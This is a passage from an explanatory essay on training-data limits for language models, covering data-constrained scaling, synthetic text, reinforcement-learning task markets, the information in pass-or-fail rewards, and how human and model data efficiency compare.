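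Two later studies worked with 100 million tokens. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier training recipe reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more compute. Their own recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a model during training, trained each new version partly on the predictions of the one before, and combined them all. After 960 passes over the data, the combination performed as well as an ordinary model would with 12.9 times as much data. A plain ensemble had already matched an ordinary model with about 10 times as much.

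Compute can replace some text. If Kim's fivefold saving held for the largest models, it would offset almost two years of dataset growth at the previous rate. But these experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth as much text as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Training eight leading models instead of one would also require eight times as many chips.

### Text that models write

Developers can also have models write training text. Meta used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1. Two years later, about 10 trillion of the tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon were synthetic, and the four models in the middle of the range trained on 22 trillion tokens each.

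Search is one way to turn compute into training text. A developer can generate many answers with a model, then train a model on those that pass a checker. Suppose 20% of the attempts at a set of problems are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, a perfect checker keeps the roughly 200 correct ones, and a model trained on these should do better than 20% on similar problems. The new information comes from the checker, because the original model could not separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

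*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes among data a model selects from existing sources, data it gains by acting in an environment, and data it writes from what it already knows. The third kind adds no outside information unless something checks it, so a model that trains only on its own unchecked writing can get worse. Suppose one document in 1,000 deals with some rare subject. If the model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none covers that subject, in which case the successor will never learn about it. Over several generations, more and more rare knowledge disappears. Keeping the original text in the training data prevents most of this loss.

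Mandal and colleagues point out that training on a model's own output often helps in practice. In their method, the new model learns from all the probabilities its predecessor gave to possible next words. If the predecessor gave "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "banana" almost nothing, the new model learns that Lyon is a more sensible mistake than banana. The original text contains only "Paris", so the probabilities help the new model learn more from the same sentence.

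The K2-Horizon team left most of its synthetic text unchecked. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. Variety was the team's main difficulty, because models asked for trillions of tokens tend to repeat a few patterns. To increase it, the team varied several features of each prompt independently. Six features with ten options each give a million prompts, and for programming tasks the team had about 66 billion combinations. The team checked for repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text compresses more. Its final synthetic text compressed about as much as natural text and code.

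This worked well enough to produce competitive models, but much of the text came from other developers' models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. K2-Horizon is therefore good evidence that synthetic text can pass on abilities that existing models have. It is much weaker evidence about whether the best model could improve by training on its own unchecked output.

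Go shows how much a model can gain from generated data when the results can be checked. A network trained only on human games learns to play roughly as people do, and more training on the same games would not bring it to AlphaZero's level. AlphaZero surpassed people by playing against itself, with the rules of Go determining who won each game. Generated text could similarly take language models beyond what human text allows, even if a generated token is less useful than a human one. For example, 500 trillion generated tokens might train a better model than ten passes through 50 trillion human tokens.

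The rules of Go contain everything a player needs to know, but a model can't learn whether a new drug has side effects by reasoning alone. Self-play in Go also supplies an opponent of the right strength, while a model that learns to reason needs a supply of new problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Mathematics with a proof checker comes closest to Go, and progress has been fastest there. However, the limit of what a model can achieve by imitation is less clear in text than in Go, because a model that has read the work of millions of people may combine knowledge that no single person has.

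### Tasks for reinforcement learning

An RL task needs an instruction, an environment to act in (such as a computer with some files on it), and a checker. With DeepSeek's training method, a model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so it needs harder tasks as it improves. People have written far fewer of these harder tasks than web pages.

Companies now sell such tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 suppliers in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Some hire overseas developers to copy websites such as DoorDash, so a model can practise ordering food without placing real orders. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

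The compute needed to train on a cheap task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize argues that compute and tasks are complements, so a laboratory that spends heavily on one and skimps on the other wastes most of its money. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The $15 price is what Anthropic charged customers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a laboratory's own costs are presumably lower. At $3 per million tokens, all five runs would cost $480.

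By 2026, developers were automating part of this work. The K2-Horizon team trained separate versions of its largest model for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, then merged them. Training used search engines, isolated computers and simulated users, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team also released software that generates tasks. Automation is easiest when a program can make both the task and its checker. For example, a program can remove a feature from a software project, ask the model to restore it, and check the result with the project's existing tests.

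In 2024, laboratories spent far more on compute than on data. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck, but apparently it has not. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on data over a year, whereas it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. This suggests that data is not yet the tighter constraint. However, when a laboratory uses its own models to write text and tasks, the expense counts as compute, so a shortage of data can show up as higher spending on compute.

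### The information in a pass-or-fail reward

Even with plenty of tasks, each attempt provides very little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result, measured in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt that is equally likely to succeed or fail provides one bit of information. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt provides only 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost certain. If each such attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a million tokens provide about 8 bits.

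Pretraining provides far more information. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.76 per token on code for one of its recent base models, so each token contained on average about 1.1 bits of information that the model could not predict. A million tokens of similar text would therefore provide about 1.1 million bits, more than 100,000 times as much as the RL attempts.

Yet counting bits is a poor way to measure what a model learns. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million chains of thought in training, so its rewards for correct answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Training on them still brought it close to o1 on the 2024 AIME. Much of the information in ordinary text is about details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, while a reward indicates whether an approach worked. If a base model can already produce 1,000 approaches to a problem, ten bits are enough to identify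 the best one. Epoch AI adds that scaling up RL can let a model do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute.

The calculation matters more when a model lacks the knowledge it needs. Rewards are a very slow way to teach facts, because the model would have to guess each fact before training could reinforce it. Rewards also provide little information for the compute used on long tasks. If each attempt takes a million tokens and 1% succeed, an attempt provides only 0.08 bits. Developers can get more from their compute by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time, but this requires a steady supply of tasks of that difficulty.

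### Whether reasoning depends on knowledge

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that AI reasoning was still fundamentally tied to knowledge. According to the paper, AI could reliably automate a kind of work if its pretraining data covered the subject well and a checker could provide feedback. The paper argued that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. If this is right, a shortage of data on a subject limits how well a model can reason about it, however much search it uses.

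As evidence, ARC Prize cited the successes of 2025, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in fields that met both conditions. It also cited Gemini 3 Deep Think's familiarity with ARC's colour code, but this familiarity does not show how badly the model would have reasoned without ARC data. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with ARC data and one without.

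The results of late 2026 rule out the strongest form of the claim, that models can only reproduce solutions they have seen, because OpenAI's models found proofs that nobody had written down. But mathematics has an enormous literature and reliable checkers, so these proofs are what one would expect from ARC Prize's two conditions.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with ARC Prize's view, because GPT-6 Astra mastered unpublished games whose particular rules it could not have learned from its training data. It may still have learned a great deal about games in general, which developers do train for. K2-Horizon's pretraining data, for instance, includes a collection that covers planning and games.

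The later results weaken the January finding but do not overturn it. Models can now discover new rules and proofs in the kinds of work their training covered. A better test would be a subject that people have written very little about and that no developer has built practice tasks for.

### How much data people need

People learn from far less text than large language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 270 million tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro trained on about 120,000 times as many tokens.

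Counting only words exaggerates how much more data a model uses than a person, because people also learn by seeing. Villalobos and colleagues treat one second of video as roughly 30 tokens. At that rate, 20 years of waking life, at 16 hours a day, comes to about 13 billion tokens, and the ratio of the model's data to the person's falls to about 2,600. The conversion is crude, and a higher figure for vision would narrow the gap further. People also start with abilities that evolution gave them, which Chollet's definition of intelligence counts as prior knowledge. And a language model learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows, so some of its additional data goes toward that breadth.

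The gap remains large when a model is trained on only as many words as a child hears and reads. The 100 million tokens in Mandal's experiments are about what a person would hear and read in seven years at 30,000 words a day. After 960 passes through this data, the combined models scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

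Human learning shows that much greater data efficiency is possible, which supports the view that better ideas could relieve a shortage of data, though perhaps not of compute. Mandal's method needs less text because it goes through the same text hundreds of times, and a future method that learns from as little data as a person does might also need a lot of computation per sentence.
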